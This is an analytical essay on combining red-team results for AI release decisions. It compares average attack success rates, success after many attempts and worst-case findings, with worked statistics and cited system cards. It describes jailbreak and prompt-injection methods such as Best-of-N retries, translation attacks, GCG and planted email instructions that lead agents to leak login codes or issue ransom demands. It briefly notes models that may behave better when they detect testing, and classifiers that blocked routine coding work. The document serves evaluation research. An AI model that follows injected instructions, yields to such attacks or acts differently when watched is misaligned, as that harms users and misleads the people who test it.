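# Averages versus worst cases in combining red-team results for release decisions

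## How red-team attempts become one number

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system, usually before its release, to find out what harmful behaviour an attacker could get from it. The attackers may be people, or AI models that write and revise attacks automatically. Much of the work is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model complies with something its safety training should make it refuse. Traditionally, a red team collected examples. It found a way to get dangerous instructions out of a model and wrote it up, and the developer tried to fix the weakness. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards reporting an attack success rate, which teams now use to argue that one system is safer than another or that a fix worked.

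Such a rate combines thousands of separate results into one figure. There are several ways to combine them, and different methods can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, which matters a good deal when someone is deciding whether to release one of them.

### The grid

The raw results form a grid. Each row is a goal, a harmful outcome the red team tries to obtain, such as a convincing phishing email. Each column is one attempt at that goal, ending in one response or action. A judge, either a person or another model, marks each cell 1 if the attempt succeeded or 0 if it failed.

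These grids can be very large. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 goals from ten harm categories, generating hundreds of thousands of attempts. Red teams then break down the results. For example, the tool in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) tabulates success rates by attack type and goal category, and uses colours to show severity.

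Real grids are also less clean than the ideal one, mostly because judges disagree about what counts as a success. Franco asked five models from five vendors to rule on each apparent success, and counted it only if at least four agreed. Over 6,840 attempts, the share found harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5% depending on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in tests of eight attacks on three small models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English.

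Some attempts don't fit into a 1 or a 0. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures, 76% if they are excluded and 80% if they count as successes.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Franco's rates divide by attempts, not by goals. One family of attacks disguised each request in six fixed ways, which made 46,956 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and produced 80 confirmed successes, or 0.17%. If each of the 80 achieved a different goal, the share of goals achieved would be 1.02%, six times as high. In another attack, a model grows a tree of candidate prompts and prunes the weak ones. The same study counts that whole search as one attempt, so an attempt can be anything from a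 single message to a search over many prompts.

### From the grid to a number

The grid has $n$ goals and $N$ attempts at each. Let $J_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ at goal $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $p_i$ be the chance that a single attempt at goal $i$ succeeds.

The **average success rate**, ASR@1, is the expected share of goals achieved when the red team tries each goal once:

$$\text{ASR@1}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

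If every row has the same number of attempts, the fraction of all cells that hold a 1 is an estimate of it.

The **coverage count** is the number of goals with at least one success:

$$C_N=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j\le N}J_{ij}$$

A team can also count harm categories in this way. A category then counts once, however many of its goals fall.

**Success after N attempts**, ASR@N, is the expected share of goals achieved at least once in $N$ attempts each. It is the coverage count over goals, in expectation, divided by the number of goals:

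$$\text{ASR@}N=\frac{\mathbb{E}[C_N]}{n}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

The term $(1-p_i)^N$ is the chance that all $N$ attempts at a goal fail. It assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Nguyen and colleagues point out that, under these assumptions, if 1% of single attempts at a goal succeed, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. They add that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks, where the attacker learns from each refusal.

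The two remaining measures need a judge who grades harm. Let $h_{ij}$ be the harm score for attempt $j$ at goal $i$. The **per-goal maximum** is the highest score for any attempt at that goal, and the **worst single finding** is the highest score in the whole grid:

$$M_i=\max_{j\le N}h_{ij},\qquad W=\max_{i}M_i$$

Reporting the worst single finding is closest to the older style of red-teaming, which Chouldechova and colleagues describe as a kind of "existence proof". One bad enough example shows that the behaviour is possible, regardless of how often it occurs.

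Researchers publish several of these quantities under the same name, "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The higher-scoring attack drew 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a goal counted as a success if the most promising response succeeded. The other attack drew only one response per goal. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better. Papers also use the same label differently. "Top-1" in one paper means that at least one attempt at a goal succeeded, while in another it means the success rate of the single best attack template across all goals. A success rate also depends on the threat model, which specifies who attacks,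 with what access and how many tries.

### Two systems that swap places

Suppose a red team tests two hypothetical systems against the same 100 goals. Each goal has a severity, which is the harm a successful attempt would cause in the real world. Ninety-nine goals have severity 1, and one has severity 10,000. Against System A, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 on ten of the severity-1 goals and never succeeds on the other 90 goals, including the severe one. Against System B, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 on every goal. Attempts are independent, and the judge scores a successful attempt at the severity of its goal and a failed attempt at zero.

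B looks five times safer by average success rate, because A's rate is $10\times0.5/100=5\%$ and B's is 1%. But if the red team makes 100 attempts at each goal, it will almost certainly achieve all ten of A's weak goals, and it will never achieve the others. In B, each goal has a $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$ chance of withstanding all 100 attempts, so the red team will achieve about 63 of the 100 goals.

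| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 5% | 1% |
| ASR@10 | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| ASR@100 | 10% | 63% |
| Coverage count, 100 attempts per goal | 10 | about 63 |
| Worst single finding, 100 attempts per goal | severity 1 | severity 10,000 with probability 63%, otherwise severity 1 |

It helps to picture the two grids, each with 10,000 cells. A's has about 500 successes, all packed into ten rows. B's has only about 100, but they lie scattered over some 63 rows, and quite likely one of those is the row that matters. The two systems change places at the eleventh attempt per goal. A red team that stopped after a single attempt per goal would find nothing wrong with B at all in 37% of cases. (Weighting each success by its severity counts against B as well.)

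The swap comes from the shape of $1-(1-p)^N$, which rises steeply near zero and then flattens. With 100 attempts, raising the per-attempt chance of achieving a goal from zero to 1% adds 63 percentage points to the chance of achieving it at least once. Raising the per-attempt chance from 50% to 100% adds practically nothing. For any given average, coverage is therefore highest when failures are spread evenly over all the goals and lowest when they are concentrated on a few.

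Real models can score similarly on one answer per query but differ widely on coverage, the share of queries that get at least one harmful answer over many attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful queries with no jailbreak wording. When each model gave one answer per query, always choosing its most likely next word, Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries and Phi-4 to 1.0%. After 10,000 random samples per query, coverage was 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 27.1% for Phi-4.

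Chouldechova and colleagues produced a similar split inside a single model. They sampled Llama 2 models 49 times per prompt under each of 49 settings. The average single-try success rate stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as sampling became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts and raised it on others from effectively zero to slightly above it, which moved the model some way from A towards B.

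Most real systems probably fall somewhere between the two. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the system reads. In one setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every target had the same 17.8% chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The lower observed rate means that some targets were much harder than others, or that attempts tended to fail together.

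### The release decision

A release decision is the developer's choice of whether a system goes to users and on what terms, often made with outside advice. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it ran internal, external and automated jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra and rechecked attacks that had worked in earlier rounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists external evaluators' input among the things that inform the company's launch decisions.

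Besides releasing or withholding a model, a developer can offer it in more than one form, or delay release, add a safeguard and test again. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

A gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns the evidence into one of these outcomes. With the same systems, goals and judge, the choice of gate can change which system passes. B is the only one to pass if the gate requires an ASR@1 of at most 2%, but A is if the gate instead allows attacks to succeed on at most 20 goals, with 100 attempts at each.

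Outsiders often find it hard to tell what the rule is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those models, complained that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. He wanted to know what higher number on the biology tests would have triggered one. Those thresholds concern what a model can do, not how often attacks on it succeed, but the same question applies to red-teaming.

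Developers also report different headline measures, and neither can be calculated from the other. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which is an average. Anthropic reported the same month that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a statement about the worst single finding.

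A release decision can go wrong in two ways. The developer may release an unsafe system. Much of the harm then falls on people who had no say in the decision, and some of it may be irreversible by the time anyone patches the model. Or the developer may hold back a safe system, and users lose its benefits.

A developer can hold back too much even when it releases a model, because safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic was "deliberately more conservative" when it launched Fable 5, and accepted that some honest scientific and security requests would go to a weaker model. Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, a filter that screens requests, and acknowledged that it raised more false alarms on routine coding and debugging.

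How sure a developer should be before release depends on the ratio of the two costs. Let $q$ be the probability that the system is unsafe, $L_{\text{ship}}$ the loss from shipping an unsafe system and $L_{\text{hold}}$ the loss from holding back a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected loss when

$$q\,L_{\text{ship}}<(1-q)\,L_{\text{hold}}$$

If the loss from shipping an unsafe system, $L_{\text{ship}}$, is 99 times the loss from holding back a safe one, the developer should release only when the probability $q$ that the system is unsafe is below 1%. But $L_{\text{ship}}$ may be very hard to estimate.

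One reason is that harm may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. For example, most earthquakes kill nobody, and a handful of disasters account for a large part of a century's earthquake deaths, so a quiet decade is poor evidence about the next one. If harm from AI misuse follows the same pattern, thousands of rude messages and clumsy scam letters could do less total harm than one answer that helps somebody cause a catastrophe. The goal of severity 10,000 in the example is a crude stand-in for that possibility. Banks and insurers have measures for such losses, including value at risk, a loss exceeded only with a stated small probability, and conditional value at risk, the average loss within the worst stated fraction of cases.

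There are five main views on which measure should decide a release: the average success rate, success after many attempts, the breadth of harm an attack unlocks, a forecast of failures at deployment scale, or severity-weighted expected harm. The views differ on whether a red team can measure rare failures before release, whether counting any success exaggerates trivial failures, how heavy-tailed harm affects averages and tail measures, and whether one narrow success should be enough to stop a release.

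## The case for gating on the average success rate

A gate on the average success rate allows a system's release only if its ASR@1 is below a set limit. This measure has some properties that the others lack, though it can look naive because real attackers don't stop after one try.

The average estimates how often an attempt from a stated mix of attempts will succeed. More testing makes the estimate more precise without pushing it up or down. If 1% of attempts succeed, a red team that makes 1,000 attempts should expect about 10 successes and one that makes 100,000 should expect about 1,000, and both will report roughly 1%. A coverage count would be much higher for the second team because it worked longer, so a developer whose gate counts any success has a reason to hire a red team that does little testing. Under an average, less testing gives a wider error bar instead, and if the gate applies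 to the top of the error bar, that makes release less likely.

The error bar on the average success rate is a standard confidence interval. If $k$ of $n$ independent attempts succeed, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains every success rate under which "$k$ or more successes" and "$k$ or fewer successes" each have at least a 2.5% chance. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The worst single finding has no comparably simple interval, because the next attempt may always turn up something worse.

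A success rate can also distinguish between systems that have all failed at least once, as most now have. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 red teamers launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They broke every model, so whether a model has ever been broken can't be used to tell the 13 apart, but the attack success rates still differ from model to model.

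Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, make the same argument about conversations. So many conversations are possible that a dangerous one probably exists for any model, and they conclude that only the probability of hitting one is useful for comparing models. For each of 68 harmful requests about weapons or cybercrime, they built a pool of 100 milder related questions, randomly drew 50 multi-turn conversations from it, and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply gave away what the harmful request asked for. In cybercrime scenarios with jailbreak text added to some questions, 50 conversations per scenario were plenty to distinguish DeepSeek-R1, whose median 95% interval for this probability was 72% to 94%, from Amazon's Nova Premier, whose median interval was 0% to 7%.

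The same experiment shows how much the result depends on the mix of attacks. Claude Sonnet 4's median interval in cybercrime was 3% to 21% under that rule, but 20% to 47% under a rule that moved towards the harmful target after each answer and backed off after each refusal.

### Averages in system cards

Developers publish rates of this kind in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of attacks that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity written by attacker models. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of training, which guards against a model scoring well only because it has learned to recognise the attacker it trained against. On prompt injection, the average share of attacks resisted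 rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of its earlier level.

These tests covered the model without the additional filters that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also warns that scores on adversarial prompts don't represent performance on ordinary traffic. The figures are useful for comparing versions on the same prompts, but much less useful for estimating how often users will see a failure.

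Comparing versions can affect what gets released. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator SecureBio, describes a test of requests for help in evading screening. With the system-level biology filters off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested the same way. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The public release followed on November 17. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so users might never have seen the difference, but a plain refusal rate showed that a layer of protection had gone missing.

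Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* is less useful for this purpose because it reports automated safety results as percentage increases or decreases against an earlier model. These show the direction of change but not the absolute level, which is needed for gating.

Even a clean comparison needs more prompts than most test sets contain, unless the change is large. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often standard benchmarks would reveal a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the chance of detecting it is 22.6%. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,679 prompts for each version. The eighteenfold drop in OpenAI's injection results is far easier to detect, so the problem mostly affects claims of modest improvement.

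### What a clean result proves

As models improve, more tests end with no failures, but this doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. Kaur's paper is mostly about what testers can conclude from such a result, which depends heavily on how rare the harm is.

If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve:

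$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medical trials in 1983. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 520 clean prompts, the rule gives 0.58% and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. For 2,100 clean prompts, the exact bound is 0.14%, or one in 701. (These bounds are one-sided. Wang and colleagues use two-sided intervals, under which 50 clean conversations leave a rate of up to 7% open.)

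Any developer can report such an upper bound from data it already has. But a bound of one in 174 is little reassurance if millions of people will use the system. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the lower bound is zero when no sample is harmful, so a clean result can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in a million tries. Estimating rates that small requires more than plain sampling.

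Kaur calls the opposite risk false certification, meaning that an unsafe model passes because the test happened to miss its failures. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, AdvBench's 520 prompts will show no failure 59.4% of the time, since $0.999^{520}\approx0.594$, and StrongREJECT's 313 prompts will show none 73.1% of the time. Getting the probability of false certification below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts at that harm rate, or 299 if the true rate is 1%.

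### How far a clean result should move belief

False certification looks only at the unsafe model. To know what a clean result is worth as evidence, one also has to ask how likely it would be if the model were acceptable. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an elevated harm rate $p_u$. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate $p_s$, which Kaur usually sets at half of $p_u$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of seeing it under the first hypothesis divided by the chance under the second:

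$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds before the test that the model is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio closer to zero is more reassuring. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the model was 50% likely to be unsafe should still put the probability at about 43% after a perfect score.

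The table gives Kaur's figures for four harm rates. The last three columns show how many clean prompts it takes to cut the odds of an unsafe model by each factor.

| Elevated harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no failure | Prompts for false certification below 5% | Odds cut by 2 | Odds cut by 10 | Odds cut by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
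| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the harm rate multiplies the number of prompts required by ten. An existing benchmark can cut the odds by a factor of ten when the harm rate is 1%, but it is nearly useless when the rate is 0.01%. Kaur uses the 1% result, which is substantial, to argue against critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

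These numbers depend on how good a model has to be to count as "acceptable". If an acceptable model never failed, the likelihood ratio at a 0.1% harm rate would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, and the sample sizes in the last three columns would roughly halve, but those in the bottom row would still be too large.

Kaur calls this limit the **evidential ceiling**, the largest factor by which one result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. For a fixed list of prompts, the most reassuring result is a clean one, so the ceiling on reassurance is the likelihood ratio of a clean result at the largest $n$ the budget allows. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the suspected rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Re-scoring or re-aggregating the same responses can't raise this ceiling. A more sensitive judge can help, because it counts borderline responses as failures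 and so raises the rate the test has to detect. Kaur doesn't claim that any kind of chemical or biological misuse occurs at a rate below this threshold, since nobody has good measurements of those base rates.

We can compare a single failure with a clean result by measuring the evidence from each in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign). With 520 prompts and a suspected failure rate of 0.1%, one failure provides 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result. At 0.001%, it provides about 266 times as much. At 1%, Kaur presents the clean result as the stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4. I'd treat that comparison with care, because at 1% a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis.

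A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate would fail two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected at either rate.

### From costs to a threshold

How small $\Lambda_0$ must be before release depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Under the expected-loss rule, $q\,L_{\text{ship}}<(1-q)\,L_{\text{hold}}$, the odds that the system is unsafe, $q/(1-q)$, must be below $1/L$, where $L=L_{\text{ship}}/L_{\text{hold}}$ is the cost of shipping an unsafe model relative to the cost of an unnecessary delay. The odds after a clean test are the prior odds $O_0$ times $\Lambda_0$. So the test is good enough for release when

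$$\Lambda_0\le\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

If a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds, the threshold $\tau$ is 0.01. The last column of the table gives the number of clean prompts required at this threshold, which is 915 at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The formula also works in reverse. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a clean run on AdvBench justifies release from even odds only if shipping an unsafe model is no more than about 1.3 times as bad as delaying a safe one, which hardly anyone believes about catastrophic misuse.

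This is an attractive way to set a gate because it replaces a feeling that the evidence is "enough" with two numbers that people can argue about. Its weakness is that the threshold depends on the prior odds. With the same cost ratio of 100, a developer who starts with odds of 1 to 100 that its model is unsafe gets a threshold of 1, and may release without running the test. Someone therefore needs to fix the prior odds before testing, preferably someone who doesn't profit from the release.

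### What counts as one trial

These sample sizes assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts are usually not independent. Authors often write them by paraphrasing a modest number of templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next version too, so the second refusal adds little information.

The usual correction divides the number of prompts by a design effect:

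$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three would give an upper bound near 2% instead of 0.57%. This is only a rough guide, and for a published bound Kaur recommends a model that represents the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial.

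Repeated sampling of each prompt creates the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Treating the prompt as the unit gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from leading developers and found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents included the information needed to correct for clustering.

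Attempts within an adaptive attack are even more dependent on each other. If an expert sends 100 messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the later messages depend on how the earlier ones went and have different chances of success. If the expert's overall approach is wrong for this model, all 100 messages may fail for that one reason, and counting them separately would make one failed campaign look like 100 pieces of reassuring evidence. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

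One trial of this kind can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is $0.1/0.9\approx0.11$, and a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together would provide less evidence than the single failure in the first case. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two rates, and a published attack success rate gives at most one of them.

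Kaur made up these percentages to show the structure, and real ones would be hard to get. Estimating the rate against unsafe models requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and estimating the rate against acceptable models requires agreement on what "acceptable" means. If the system under test behaves better because it detects the test, both estimates will make it look safer than it is.

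### The wrong mix of attacks

An error bar accounts only for random sampling error. If the test prompts differ from what the system will meet after release, even a huge sample with no successful attacks puts no upper bound on the success rate in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public benchmark, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This isn't surprising, since the benchmarks are designed to imitate attackers. The comparison can't show whether they imitate attackers well, because that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

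*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives better evidence of how quickly a skilled team can change the success rate. The US AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal standards agency, first published it in January 2025 and has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The paper describes tests on agents running an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent was given an ordinary job, such as handling email, and met planted text that told it to do something harmful instead. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US and UK AI safety institutes then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments.

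The average success rate doesn't rise when testers repeat the same attacks, but it can rise sevenfold as testers get better. A developer who gates on the average therefore has to specify the attacks as carefully as the limit and update them for each model.

### Averages over unlike tasks

The main criticism of the average is that it gives each goal the same weight, regardless of what would happen if an attacker achieved it. This criticism would apply even with perfect sampling.

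CAISI's tests make this concrete. Five of the things attackers tried to make the agent do were:

- send a harmless email to a stranger
- download and run a malicious script
- send a stranger a two-factor login code
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand

The average success rate over the five was 57%. The separate rates were far apart. The malicious script was both highly successful and highly dangerous, since running one can open the way to many other attacks. The theft of data succeeded much less often, but CAISI argues that its low rate is no reason to dismiss it, given the damage. A patch that stopped only the harmless email could lower the average by up to 20 percentage points and leave the ransom attack exactly as it was. (When CAISI tried each attack 25 times,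 the average rose to 80%, which is the opening for those who would gate on repeated attempts.)

There is a similar case in medicine, with many more goals. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested 11 models on 690 clinical scenarios written by three clinicians. Many of the scenarios had misleading or missing details. Scores ran from 0 for complete failure to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973, among the best, but scored 0 on at least one scenario. The scenarios ranged from chest pain and suicidal thoughts to medical billing, which was among the areas with the lowest scores. A model could therefore raise its average more by improving its billing codes than by fixing its one disastrous answer to a patient.

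Feier and colleagues conclude that the spread of scores and the worst score are better guides to clinical reliability than the mean, but their own results give some reason for caution about the worst score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model with a mean of 0.887, had a minimum of 0.53, which equals GPT-5's and is higher than Claude Opus 4.1's. Few hospitals would prefer GPT-3.5 Turbo on that basis. The minimum depends on one response out of 690, so it is a very noisy way to rank models, though that response may well deserve investigation.

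### Rates by category

Defenders of the average can accept the criticism and keep the method. The problem is pooling unlike goals, so a developer can calculate a separate rate for each category of harm, put a bound on each rate, and require every category to pass.

OpenAI already reports some results in this form. In the GPT-6 Astra card, a set of deliberately tricky workplace tasks led to an unintended harmful outcome 3.4% of the time overall. The rates for specific outcomes included 6.8% for unauthorised transactions, 4.3% for data leaks and 0.0% for destructive actions. When OpenAI added a policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval, the overall rate fell to 3.0%, but leaks rose to 4.5% and service disruption rose from 0.0% to 0.3%. Those increases may be noise, but it's impossible to tell because OpenAI's table has no sample sizes or intervals. The 0.0% for destructive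 actions is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the upper bound would be about 3% with 100 trials but about 0.1% with 3,000.

Kaur's proposed reporting template would fill that gap, and nearly all of it is record-keeping. For each category, a developer would state the threat model, what it counted as one trial, the exact number of trials and failures, the correlation within prompt families, the upper bound, and the cost ratio and prior odds behind the threshold.

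Bounding the success rate in each category takes many more prompts than bounding the average. Splitting 520 prompts evenly over ten categories leaves 52 in each, and no successful attacks in 52 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 5.6%, ten times as high as for the pooled set. If the categories are independent, all ten bounds will hold only about 60% of the time. Making them hold jointly at 95% raises each upper bound to nearly 10%. A developer who wants joint bounds as tight as the pooled one needs more than ten times as many prompts.

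The categories also shouldn't share one threshold. An unwanted email and help with a biological weapon have very different cost ratios, and a higher $L$ means a smaller $\tau$ and a larger sample. If the gravest failures are also the rarest, the required sample grows for both reasons. For common harms, a per-category average with an upper bound is a workable gate that developers have the resources to apply. If a developer suspects that the harm rate is lower than any feasible test could certify, Kaur wants it to say so in the report and name the other evidence it relies on.

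## The case for gating on success after many attempts

The average success rate treats an attack as a random draw from a list of prompts, but deliberate attackers choose their targets, can retry with little effort, and usually need only one success. On this view, the release decision should depend on how much a determined attacker achieves within a stated budget. The gate should therefore limit ASR@N, the expected share of goals achieved at least once in N attempts each, with N set to match the attackers the developer is worried about.

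Retrying costs an attacker little money. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 (a token is a word or part of one). If a request takes 200 tokens and an answer takes 500, one attempt costs about two cents, and 10,000 attempts at one goal cost $216. A red team spends more because it has to cover every goal. At the same prices, 10,000 attempts at each of 159 goals would cost about $34,000, not counting the cost of a judge. Attackers also risk losing access, since a provider that notices thousands of similar requests can close the account.

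ASR@N measures the success of an attacker who keeps trying to achieve one goal. An attacker who would accept any goal on the list is more likely to succeed. Against System B in the earlier example, trying each goal once gives such an attacker a 63% chance of achieving at least one. An attacker with a universal jailbreak, a method that works across most goals, hardly needs to retry.

A fixed N also removes the incentive to test lightly, which a plain coverage count creates. If the gate specifies 10,000 attempts per goal, a team that stops at 100 can't present its result as final. It has to run the remaining attempts, or forecast the result at 10,000 and show the error bar.

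### From coding tests to Best-of-N jailbreaking

Counting the best of several tries predates its use in jailbreaking. In 2021, Chen and colleagues scored code-writing models on whether at least one of N programs passed a set of tests. Feng, Liu and colleagues point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) that this is the same quantity as ASR@N, with a working program in place of a harmful answer.

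Chen and colleagues also had a neat way to estimate it. Suppose a tester makes $n$ attempts at a goal and $c$ of them succeed. The chance that a random $N$ of those attempts include at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

If one of 200 attempts succeeded, a random 100 of them would include it half the time, so the estimate for 100 attempts is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 0.5% into $1-(1-p)^{100}$ would give only 39%. But drawing random subsets works only if the test had at least as many attempts as the estimate covers, so a test of 100 attempts can't give a figure for 10,000.

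Hughes, Price and colleagues brought repeated tries to safety testing in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Their automated attacker submits up to 10,000 slightly varied versions of a request and stops when one works. Success rates climbed steeply with the number of tries, even though the variations were simple, and the climb followed a regular pattern:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\approx aN^{-b}$$

The exponent $b$ sets how fast the success rate approaches 100%. It varied considerably across combinations of attack, model and judge, and the only way to find it was to fit a line to the data.

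Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, argue that testers should build repeated sampling into every attack. They measure the expected per-goal maximum, which is the expected value of the highest harm score among $n$ responses to a goal. Counting a score above 0.5 as a success turns this measure into ASR@n. They ran four existing attacks on four small open models, using 100 goals from HarmBench, and compared one response per goal with 50. The table gives their results for GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that refines a prompt over hundreds of steps.

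| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with the "circuit breakers" defence | 3% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after starting to comply | 6% | 37% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 on one response and less safe on 50, but this reversal occurred under only one of the four attacks, so it doesn't hold in general. The two defended models in the bottom rows are a more useful comparison for a gate. They are three percentage points apart on one response and 26 points apart on 50. The circuit-breaker model stayed at or below 11% under all four attacks, so repeated sampling doesn't make every system look unsafe.

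Beyer and colleagues also found that one more step of refining a prompt took as much computing as sampling 45 to 354 more responses, depending on the attack. This supports the claim that attackers will retry, because retrying is often the option that takes the least computing.

### How SABER forecasts the curve

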